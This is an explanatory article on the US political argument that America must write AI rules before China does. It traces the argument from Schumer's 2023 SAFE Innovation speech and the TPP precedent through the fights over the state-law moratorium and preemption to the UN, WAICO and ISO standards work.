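# "If America doesn't write the rules for AI, China will": the argument and the evidence

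## What did Schumer say, and where did the argument come from?

"If America doesn't write the rules for AI, China will" is a stock argument in American politics. Politicians who use it claim that either the United States or China will write the world's rules for artificial intelligence, so the United States has to act first. They have used it since at least 2019, both for and against regulation. Supporters of regulation say the United States should pass AI laws because other countries adopt rules that already exist. Opponents say it should block such laws because the country that leads in the technology sets the rules, and regulation slows that country down.

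The best-known statement of the argument comes from Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then Senate majority leader. He made it on June 21, 2023, when he launched his SAFE Innovation Framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The familiar sentence, "If America doesn't write the rules for AI, China will," paraphrases him. In the transcript from CSIS (2023), Schumer says, "If we don't set the norms for AI's proper uses, others will," then warns that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game." His office's prepared text, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, has the same passage almost word for word.

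The slogan is closer to the one-page summary that accompanied the speech than to the speech itself. Senate Democrats' *SAFE Innovation Framework* says the United States must "write the rules of the road on AI" instead of leaving the standards to adversaries, and the only adversary it names is the Chinese Communist Party. The speech is more careful, referring to "others," who might be anybody, and saying only that the Chinese party "could" get ahead. The summary uses "adversaries" instead of "others" and drops the "could." TheBlaze's *Sen. Chuck Schumer reveals new AI framework to combat supercharged disinformation* quoted the summary's "rules of the road" line and added that Congress was racing against the clock.

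The China passage takes up three sentences of a long speech. It appears under "Foundations," the part about protecting democracy, just after a warning that algorithms that didn't align with American values could undermine elections. Schumer then turned to what he called a more immediate problem, fabricated footage of candidates and chatbots aimed at millions of voters, perhaps as early as the following year. In this speech, then, his worry about China was mostly about democracy, and less about trade and military power. His remedy was to develop guardrails that fit with democracy and encourage other nations to use them.

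Gregory Allen of CSIS asked Schumer about the European Union's AI Act and about proposals in the United Kingdom, Singapore, China and Brazil. Schumer replied that none of them had captured the world's imagination. If the American proposal was good enough, he said, "the rest of the world will follow," because the United States has the largest economy and leads in innovation, and because most countries would like to see one system. In his account, other countries would adopt the American rules voluntarily. But the idea of a two-country race doesn't fit well with Allen's list of five places that were already writing rules.

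Schumer had been thinking along these lines for some months. Fox News reported before the speech that he had called China's efforts to regulate AI "a wake-up call to the nation." In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, and Schumer responded that month by proposing American regulation under which companies would let independent experts test their systems before release.

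### What became of the framework

SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covers both national security and the jobs that AI might eliminate. Accountability covers misinformation, bias, copyright and legal liability. Foundations covers democratic values and elections, and under that heading the one-page summary lists stopping the Chinese government from writing the rules. Explainability concerns what information AI developers owe the public and the government. Schumer wanted companies to find a way to explain to users, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer. He put innovation, his "North Star," above all four, reasoning that people who think AI is unsafe will slow or stop its development. The framework listed aims but named no regulator, set no penalties and did not specify which systems a law should cover.

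Asked how long legislation would take, Schumer said, "Months would be the proper timeline." He thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for the subject, so in the autumn of 2023 he held nine "AI Insight Forums," closed meetings where senators heard from executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. At the end of the second forum, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, he was still aiming for comprehensive, bipartisan legislation and said that almost all the experts present had asked for sustained federal investment.

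Schumer and his colleagues found it easier to agree on AI funding than on rules. On May 15, 2024, he and three other senators, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI policy in the Senate. More than 150 experts had taken part in the forums behind it, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). The reception was mostly critical, as that title indicates, although some in industry, including IBM's chief executive, praised the roadmap. It endorsed $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defense and left the drafting of laws to the committees. The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, described the group's objective as complementing the committees' work. Schumer then convened the committee chairs and urged them to send bills to the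 floor on deepfakes, bias, workers and transparency (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*).

No comprehensive law followed. Democrats lost the Senate that November, and Schumer lost control of its agenda. Congress has since passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). They described the Senate as still working to craft a framework and asked for binding safety standards in place of voluntary commitments.

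Schumer faced criticism over the delay after the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland ran against him for party leader and made AI regulation central to his campaign, as Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*. Van Hollen said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks. On the same day, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained in a letter to both men that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI. Schumer won the vote, which MPR News reported on December 1 in *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). He will be majority leader again in the next Congress, about three and a half years after he gave his timeline in months.

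By September 2026, Schumer's emphasis had changed. That month he asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the Trump administration tests powerful AI models before release, keeps advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and is preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Fingerlakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reported that he complained the administration had not made its testing framework public. A few days later, on the Senate floor, he called export restrictions the strongest tool for slowing China's AI development and said they should be paired with domestic safeguards. According to Fingerlakes1.com's *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026), he denied that safety rules would necessarily make American companies lose their lead, and warned that a major AI failure could damage it.

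During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the following week, Schumer accused President Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race." The White House answered that it ran the most rigorous export control regime in modern history, and that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a bill that Schumer introduced with senators of both parties to keep chipmaking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. Under the bill, if allied governments did not impose matching controls, the United States would apply its own to their companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of the equipment maker ASML. In November, Schumer cited approvals for the export of some 900,000 advanced chips to China within six months and called for three bills to tighten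 controls, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Demokrat Senatör Schumer, Trump'ı Çin'e yapay zeka çipleri satarak ulusal güvenliği tehlikeye*.

Chip controls and rule-writing are different strategies. In 2023 Schumer hoped that other countries would choose American rules because they were good. The 2026 bill would force allies to follow an American rule in order to keep China behind. The phrase "leap ahead of us" connects the two strategies, because it already tied the power to set rules to a lead in technology.

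### The argument before AI

Schumer's line was familiar in Washington. President Barack Obama had used it to argue for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries that left China out. In his State of the Union address of January 2015, Obama told Congress that "China wants to write the rules for the world's fastest-growing region," and that America should write them instead. He repeated the point that October, when negotiators finished the text. "Rules" was a fair description, because the TPP covered intellectual property, labor, state-owned companies and electronic commerce as well as tariffs.

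By 2019, people were applying the argument to AI. In February, President Trump signed an executive order directing the government to drive the development of technical standards for AI. In May, 42 countries, including the United States, adopted AI principles drawn up at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. That same month, a group of leading Chinese research institutions and companies issued the Beijing AI Principles. Press accounts began to describe a contest between the United States and China over norms. In December, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy.

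In June 2021 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, argued that the United States had to write the rules for AI before China did. That month Washington and Brussels also launched a Trade and Technology Council, which Raimondo co-chaired and whose agenda included technology standards. With the council, the argument took a form in which America would write the rules together with Europe. Europe had a smaller role in Schumer's version two years later.

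Obama's prediction was tested when President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the TPP on January 23, 2017, before the agreement had taken effect. China did not then write the rules. The other eleven countries, led by Japan, kept most of the text and signed it in March 2018 as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership. They suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property, including the long protection for drug-test data and the longer copyright terms that American negotiators had pushed for. China applied to join in September 2021.

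So a third party completed the agreement, using mostly American drafting, and China asked to sign up to rules it had not written. The United States did lose something by being absent, since its partners dropped clauses that mainly it had wanted. Some evidence also supports Obama's argument. China belongs to a second regional trade agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which took effect in 2022 and has weaker requirements on subjects such as data and labor. But the Southeast Asian countries initiated that agreement, and calling its rules Chinese gives them too little credit.

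The TPP shows that "if we don't, China will" does not hold automatically, but applying this result directly to AI would be a mistake. It is a single case, and nobody can know what China would have done if the TPP had collapsed altogether. The Americans left after the text was finished, so the episode shows what happens when the main author leaves, not what happens when it never starts. A trade agreement also rewards members with access to each other's markets, and Japan had a large market of its own to offer. In AI, the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a middle-sized country may have less to bargain with.

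### What the argument assumes

Taken apart, the rule-setting argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody will soon set rules for AI that apply across the world.
2. Only the United States or China can do it.
3. The rules will have the writer's values built into them.
4. What Washington does at home decides which of the two it will be.

Without the first, there is no race, because each country can keep its own rules. Without the second, the EU or Japan may write the rules if America doesn't, which most Americans would find easier to live with. That is roughly what happened in trade. The third is plausible, but the TPP complicates it, because partners can strike out clauses they dislike and the country that wrote the rules can change its mind. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support at the World Trade Organization for rules on cross-border data flows much like those it had written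 into the TPP.

The choice of policy depends on the fourth premise, because supporters and opponents of AI regulation can agree on the other three and still want opposite laws. Schumer's words could support either side. Setting norms first suggests passing a law, while a fear that China will "leap ahead" can just as well suggest leaving developers alone. He gave some reasons for thinking that the world would follow a good American law, but none for the second premise.

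The word "rules" is also ambiguous. Schumer's speech and summary refer to at least four kinds of rules within about a page, and different people make each kind.

Norms are shared expectations about how AI may be used, and no court enforces them. In November 2024, for instance, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a norm that neither country imposed on the other. Technical standards are voluntary specifications that experts and national delegations agree on through bodies such as the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems. Such a standard can matter a great deal once a law or contract requires it.

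Schumer meant binding law when he spoke of guardrails that companies would have to accept. A statute applies mostly within the country that passes it, though it can also cover foreign companies that sell there. Treaties are also binding, but on governments, and they sometimes affect AI unintentionally. For example, the trade pact that succeeded the TPP generally bars its members from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale.

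Companies also build defaults into their products, such as which requests a model refuses, which languages it handles well, and what it puts in an answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Schumer was talking about these defaults when he spoke of programming algorithms to align with "our values." They reach other countries with the product, and no foreign parliament has to approve them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and retrain it to behave differently, but users who don't retrain it get the developer's choices.

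The two-country premise looks strongest for defaults, because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. It looks weakest for standards, because each member country has one vote at ISO. As for the fourth premise, an act of Congress would directly change only American law. It could affect the other three kinds of rule only through how companies, standards delegates and diplomats responded to it.

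## How have supporters and opponents of AI regulation used it?

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation who use this argument share the same four premises, the last of which is that policy in Washington decides whether America or China writes the rules. Supporters add that countries copy rules that already exist, and conclude that Congress must pass AI laws. Opponents add that the country with the leading technology sets the rules, and conclude that Congress must not slow down American AI.

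Few politicians explain the step they add to the argument, and many talk only about beating China, without mentioning rules. This omission matters because even if a country had the best AI in the world, other governments could still ignore its ideas about regulation.

### Legislate first

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the pro-regulation version of the argument in June 2026. She said that an AI bill she had helped to draft "positions the United States to set the global standard on AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). She did not explain how an American statute would become a global standard. Schumer said in 2023 that other countries would choose to follow it.

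A stronger argument than either of them made is that governments have practical reasons to copy a foreign AI law. A government that wants to regulate AI must define which systems are dangerous, decide what developers have to test and disclose, and hire people who can check the results. Most governments have few such people, so copying a law that already works saves them a lot of effort. Companies may help the law spread, because a developer that has paid to comply with one set of rules would like other countries to adopt the same set. If Congress passes nothing, a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that wants a model statute will have to look to Europe or China.

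Rules might also make American products easier to sell. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, argued that people and companies won't widely adopt AI until they trust it, and that the American lead was large enough to leave time for safeguards. The essay called China's best alternative to ChatGPT subpar, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, only four months after OpenAI released its first model of that kind (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Supporters of regulation can no longer say that America has years to spare, so they have to argue that good rules would cause little delay.

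### Lead first

Opponents of regulation were making their own version of the argument before Schumer's speech. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas such as facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who chaired a national commission on AI and security, made the same point about AI in general some time before October 2022. He wanted to wait until something bad happened and then work out how to regulate it. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," he said, in an interview that Navigating AI Risks quotes. This was at best an incomplete description of China, where the government began requiring companies in 2022 to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms.

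Zuckerberg and Schmidt were talking about speed, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 connected the AI race to rules: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

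The reasoning behind this is plausible. Regulators and standards committees work on the products that already exist, and they depend on the engineers who understand those products. A product's defaults also spread as more people use it. A law that slows the leading companies therefore reduces their country's influence over the rules, and it may not apply to the companies in second place.

But the step needs a lead that lasts long enough for rules to form around it. The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because AI methods spread quickly through papers, copying and staff moves, and because customers can switch models. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A defender of the Action Plan could reply that the plan refers to the largest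 ecosystem, not the best model, and that wide use can outlast a technical lead. That is a fair reply, but China could also win through wide use, because Chinese companies give away strong open-weight models. In The Wire China in 2025, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke judged that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had set the world standard for the performance of such models.

OpenAI gave the White House a detailed version of the argument in March 2025, while the administration was preparing the plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, listed American state laws among China's strategic advantages, alongside China's ability to marshal resources and its Belt and Road program of infrastructure projects abroad. He wrote that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones because states could enforce them more easily against American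 companies. He proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state rules on the safety of advanced models. He also wanted American officials to promote American AI abroad, so that as many countries as possible would build on what he called democratic infrastructure.

Lehane counted 781 AI-related state bills that year. Such counts exaggerate the burden, since most bills never become law. Sacks later said there were more than 1,000 bills, of which over 100 had passed. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, describes this claim as often repeated but disputed.

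#### The moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri notes that proponents warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision as a condition on a new $500 million program for AI in the states.

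The Senate Commerce Committee collected endorsements of the pause in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, wrote that a state-by-state approach was "holding back the United States in the global AI race against China." Some other backers wanted federal rules eventually. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called for "smart AI regulation" and defended the pause as a way to get it right.

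On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the argument about the race with China had not kept Republicans united, and many Republican governors objected to giving up their own states' laws.

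#### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025, Cruz proposed a broader framework and a first bill, the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let AI developers ask the government to waive or modify federal rules that obstruct their work, for two years at a time. Developers would still have to limit risks to health and consumers and report incidents. The White House science office would coordinate the requests, and Congress would receive regular reports on which rules agencies had waived, to help it decide whether to change them permanently.

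Introducing the bill, Cruz warned that without American leadership, "the values that infuse AI development and deployment will not be American ones" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*). The rules he had in mind were mostly product defaults. His op-ed that month, *Will AI’s Future be American?*, noted that both parties chose to regulate the internet lightly in the 1990s and that decades of American dominance followed. That precedent is better evidence about companies than about rules, since Europe wrote the privacy law that many other countries imitated.

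In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity welcomed the framework as an alternative to waiting for "a patchwork of state laws or China to establish the ground rules." This casts California as Schumer cast the Chinese Communist Party, as the one that will write the rules if Washington hesitates. The argument fits the SANDBOX Act poorly, because the bill's waivers cover federal rules, not state laws.

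#### The executive order

President Trump pursued the moratorium's aim by executive order on December 11, 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones and deny some broadband money to the states that have them. An executive order can't override state laws as the moratorium would have, and OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its submission that doing so would take an act of Congress. So Trump also told his advisers to draft such a law, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

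The order doesn't mention China or other countries' rules, but Trump made the comparison when he spoke to reporters. He said that "there's only going to be one winner" and that Chinese companies have a single place to go for approvals (ClickOrlando, *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations*, 2025). "China is unified because they have one vote," he said, meaning President Xi's (NewsNation, *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws*, 2025). Trump's description of China as a country that regulates from a single office differs from Schmidt's and leads to a different conclusion. Trump said of his own plan that "you can have disapproval too, but it's one source," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Taken literally, that is an argument for a federal regulator that can refuse approval.

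### People who want both

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made both versions of the argument to the Senate. In May 2023, a month before Schumer's speech, he proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. He said the United States should act first, though effective rules would have to be global. In May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for the American lead. He asked instead for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

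At that 2025 hearing, Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Cantwell said "we want to win against China." Despite sharing this goal, they were on opposite sides of the moratorium within weeks.

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also disagreed on how best to thwart China when they advised the White House on its Action Plan. Google and OpenAI both asked for federal preemption of state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, and wanted fewer procedural barriers to deployment.

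When the two parties agree, it is sometimes on export controls rather than AI safety rules. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, members of both parties said that America could lose its edge to China without stronger safeguards. These were mainly controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). The parties remained divided over rules for American companies, and several Republicans said that restricting those companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors.

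The bill Trahan was describing is the most serious attempt to combine the two versions of the argument. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Each sponsor promoted it with a different version. Obernolte said it would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI," and Trahan talked about the global standard.

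The draft applies to developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the draft defines as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they handle serious safety incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. According to Trahan's office, the bill would create federal standards for audits and whistleblower protections, and state attorneys general could enforce them. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

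Preemption can serve the pro-regulation version of the argument, since foreign governments can copy one federal law more easily than fifty state laws. But this draft would displace laws that states have already passed. Trahan's office named a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turns the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. People who believe that countries copy existing rules have particular reason to worry about this, because the existing American rules are state laws.

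After the midterms, Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

### Writing the rules with China

On September 23, 2026, the day before President Xi was due in Washington, Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate AI standards with Xi. They wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and monitor the most advanced models, on human control of autonomous systems, and on technical ways to check that both sides comply. "What our two countries develop as guardrails will serve as a standard" for the world, they wrote in the letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

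Sixteen months earlier, Cantwell had wanted to win against China. The letter still calls for American leadership in AI, but with both countries writing the rules rather than one of them alone.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken the opposite position that spring, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard," a description that covers Britain and Japan as well as China. Yet within days the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them.

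The senators acknowledged that AI safety would take cooperation among many countries, but they still expected the others to adopt what Washington and Beijing had agreed. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) questions this focus on two countries. It reviews the academic and policy literature that describes the rivalry as a new cold war, and concludes that the two-sided framing may misrepresent where the world's AI capabilities are. It calls for more research on what third countries are doing, including those in the global South.

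### Who benefits from the argument?

Critics have long said that the rivalry with China is most useful to the companies that invoke it. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), published two months before Schumer's speech, observed that industry and national security figures were increasingly using the race to resist regulation of large technology companies. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Cambridge professor Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

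Some AI companies and investors have promoted the argument. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI," according to Transformer, whose article draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says help China. OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal it makes. Transformer also cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AI, and that one official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. Bloomberg Government reported that the December 2025 order followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz.

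All this shows that companies find the argument useful, but that doesn't make it wrong. Their interests also can't explain why Schumer and Trahan use it to justify rules the companies would have to obey.

The criticism also addresses a narrower claim than the rule-setting argument, namely that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that Beijing is not in that race and cares more about spreading existing AI through its economy. If they are right, the case for deregulating to win the race is much weaker. But China could still want to write the rules for AI. As evidence that it takes AI governance seriously, they cite its 2025 action plan, which calls for global technical standards.

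The critics also accept that the two countries compete. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call rivalry inevitable for now, and Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having but doesn't justify giving up ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Ó hÉigeartaigh even concedes in his paper that AI could at some point let the leading country make its advantage permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces that passage. Chinese officials talk about competition too. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sees a comparable willingness in Beijing to loosen rules to move faster, and points out that the final version of its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a general licensing requirement that was in the draft.

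It is harder to establish whether the argument changes anyone's mind. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," but the moratorium's backers used the China argument and lost. The public seems less concerned about speed than lobbyists are. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and about one in ten preferred speed. These figures don't measure how the China argument affects that preference. To measure that, a pollster would have to present the argument to a random half of respondents and compare their answers with the other half's.

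## Who is writing international AI rules now?

No government or organization has written AI rules that bind the whole world. The strictest rules with effects across borders come from the European Union, where neither the United States nor China has a vote. The United Nations has adopted nonbinding texts on AI, and China is still setting up a new organization in Shanghai. The United States led much of the work on international AI rules until 2024 but now opposes most of it. China has become steadily more active since 2023.

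### The United Nations

Any member state can propose a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, so governments are not legally required to follow them.

The United States drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which passed without a vote on March 21, 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. It asked governments to stop using AI systems that can't operate in line with human rights law, and to help poorer countries benefit from the technology. On July 1, again without a vote, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure they need for AI. That resolution also called for a business environment free of discrimination, which echoes China's complaints about American export controls. More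 than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it.

Each country therefore got some of its own priorities into a UN text, as one would expect from the rule-setting argument. But each also backed the other's text, and neither was trying to shut the other out. Their support was easier to give because the resolutions were non-binding.

Two smaller countries, Spain and Costa Rica, led the UN negotiations that created a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence, but they don't tell governments what to do. At the Dialogue, governments and others discuss safety, the compatibility of national rules, and the gap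 between rich and poor countries. The Dialogue does not cover military AI.

The United States did not block the consensus in August, but in September it publicly opposed the whole project. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no.

The vote shows how isolated the United States had become on this subject, but it doesn't show that China runs the panel. According to CSIS, many developing countries wanted governments to have a say over the panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit. China sided with the developing countries and warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations." Its influence at the UN seems to come largely from supporting what many countries already want, which is a weaker kind of power than writing the rules.

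CSIS judged that America's absence substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, because it is hard to govern a technology without the country that leads in it. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch even though the US government did not.

### China's own initiatives

China has also issued several proposals in its own name. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for respect for national sovereignty, testing of AI systems according to their risk, and a bigger say for developing countries. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In 2024, China added a plan for training and infrastructure in developing countries. In July 2025, it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, three days after the Trump administration released its own plan. No other country voted on these documents, and they are not binding.

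The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a more serious undertaking because it rests on an agreement between governments. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization set up to promote cooperation and "global governance" on AI. Its main functions are harmonizing technical standards, making different AI products work together, and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities.

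Official accounts of the agreement describe hardly any duties for members. A Chinese state television report, carried in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), says the agreement covers the organization's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. The organization's priority will be helping developing countries through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The report adds that joining won't affect members' cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

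That promise probably helps WAICO recruit members, but it makes strict rules unlikely. Influence is more likely to come from the work on technical standards. If WAICO agrees on voluntary specifications and members then write them into their laws or government contracts, Chinese preferences could spread even though no member accepted an obligation at the start.

The founders are ten African and twelve Asian countries, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). That leaves out the United States, Canada, Britain and every EU member. It also leaves out many of the governments that came to Shanghai that week. The AI conference that opened the day after the founding drew officials from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals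 major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and the organization had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. He was still talking about getting it into operation (曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026).

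WAICO's founding agreement offers some support for the idea that rules reflect the values of whoever writes them. It upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits," a phrase that Chinese diplomats also use for the Belt and Road program. But a slogan like this does not set rules for what an AI model may say.

China is also offering material help. At the conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and said China would bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A developing country could sensibly join for these benefits without having a view on who should write the rules.

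China Economic Review describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Such a push would seem to conflict with China's 2025 plan, which treats the UN as the main forum. Chinese officials deny any conflict and say WAICO will support the UN's work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. In the same speech, he said AI governance can't be left to a handful of countries or companies.

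### Technical standards

Engineers and national delegations do much of the detailed work on AI standards in SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC set up in 2017. National standards bodies propose projects and vote on them. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a standard without allies.

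The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat, which circulates drafts and organizes meetings. The committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post, and its first full meeting was in Beijing. ISO requires chairs to set aside national loyalties, so his job didn't give China control. With dozens of national delegations also involved, it's hard to say whether the United States or China was writing the rules.

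At the International Telecommunication Union, by contrast, companies can join as members and submit proposals themselves, although only governments are full members. Chinese companies made their 2019 facial recognition proposals this way, which worried American officials because the companies were describing systems they hoped to sell.

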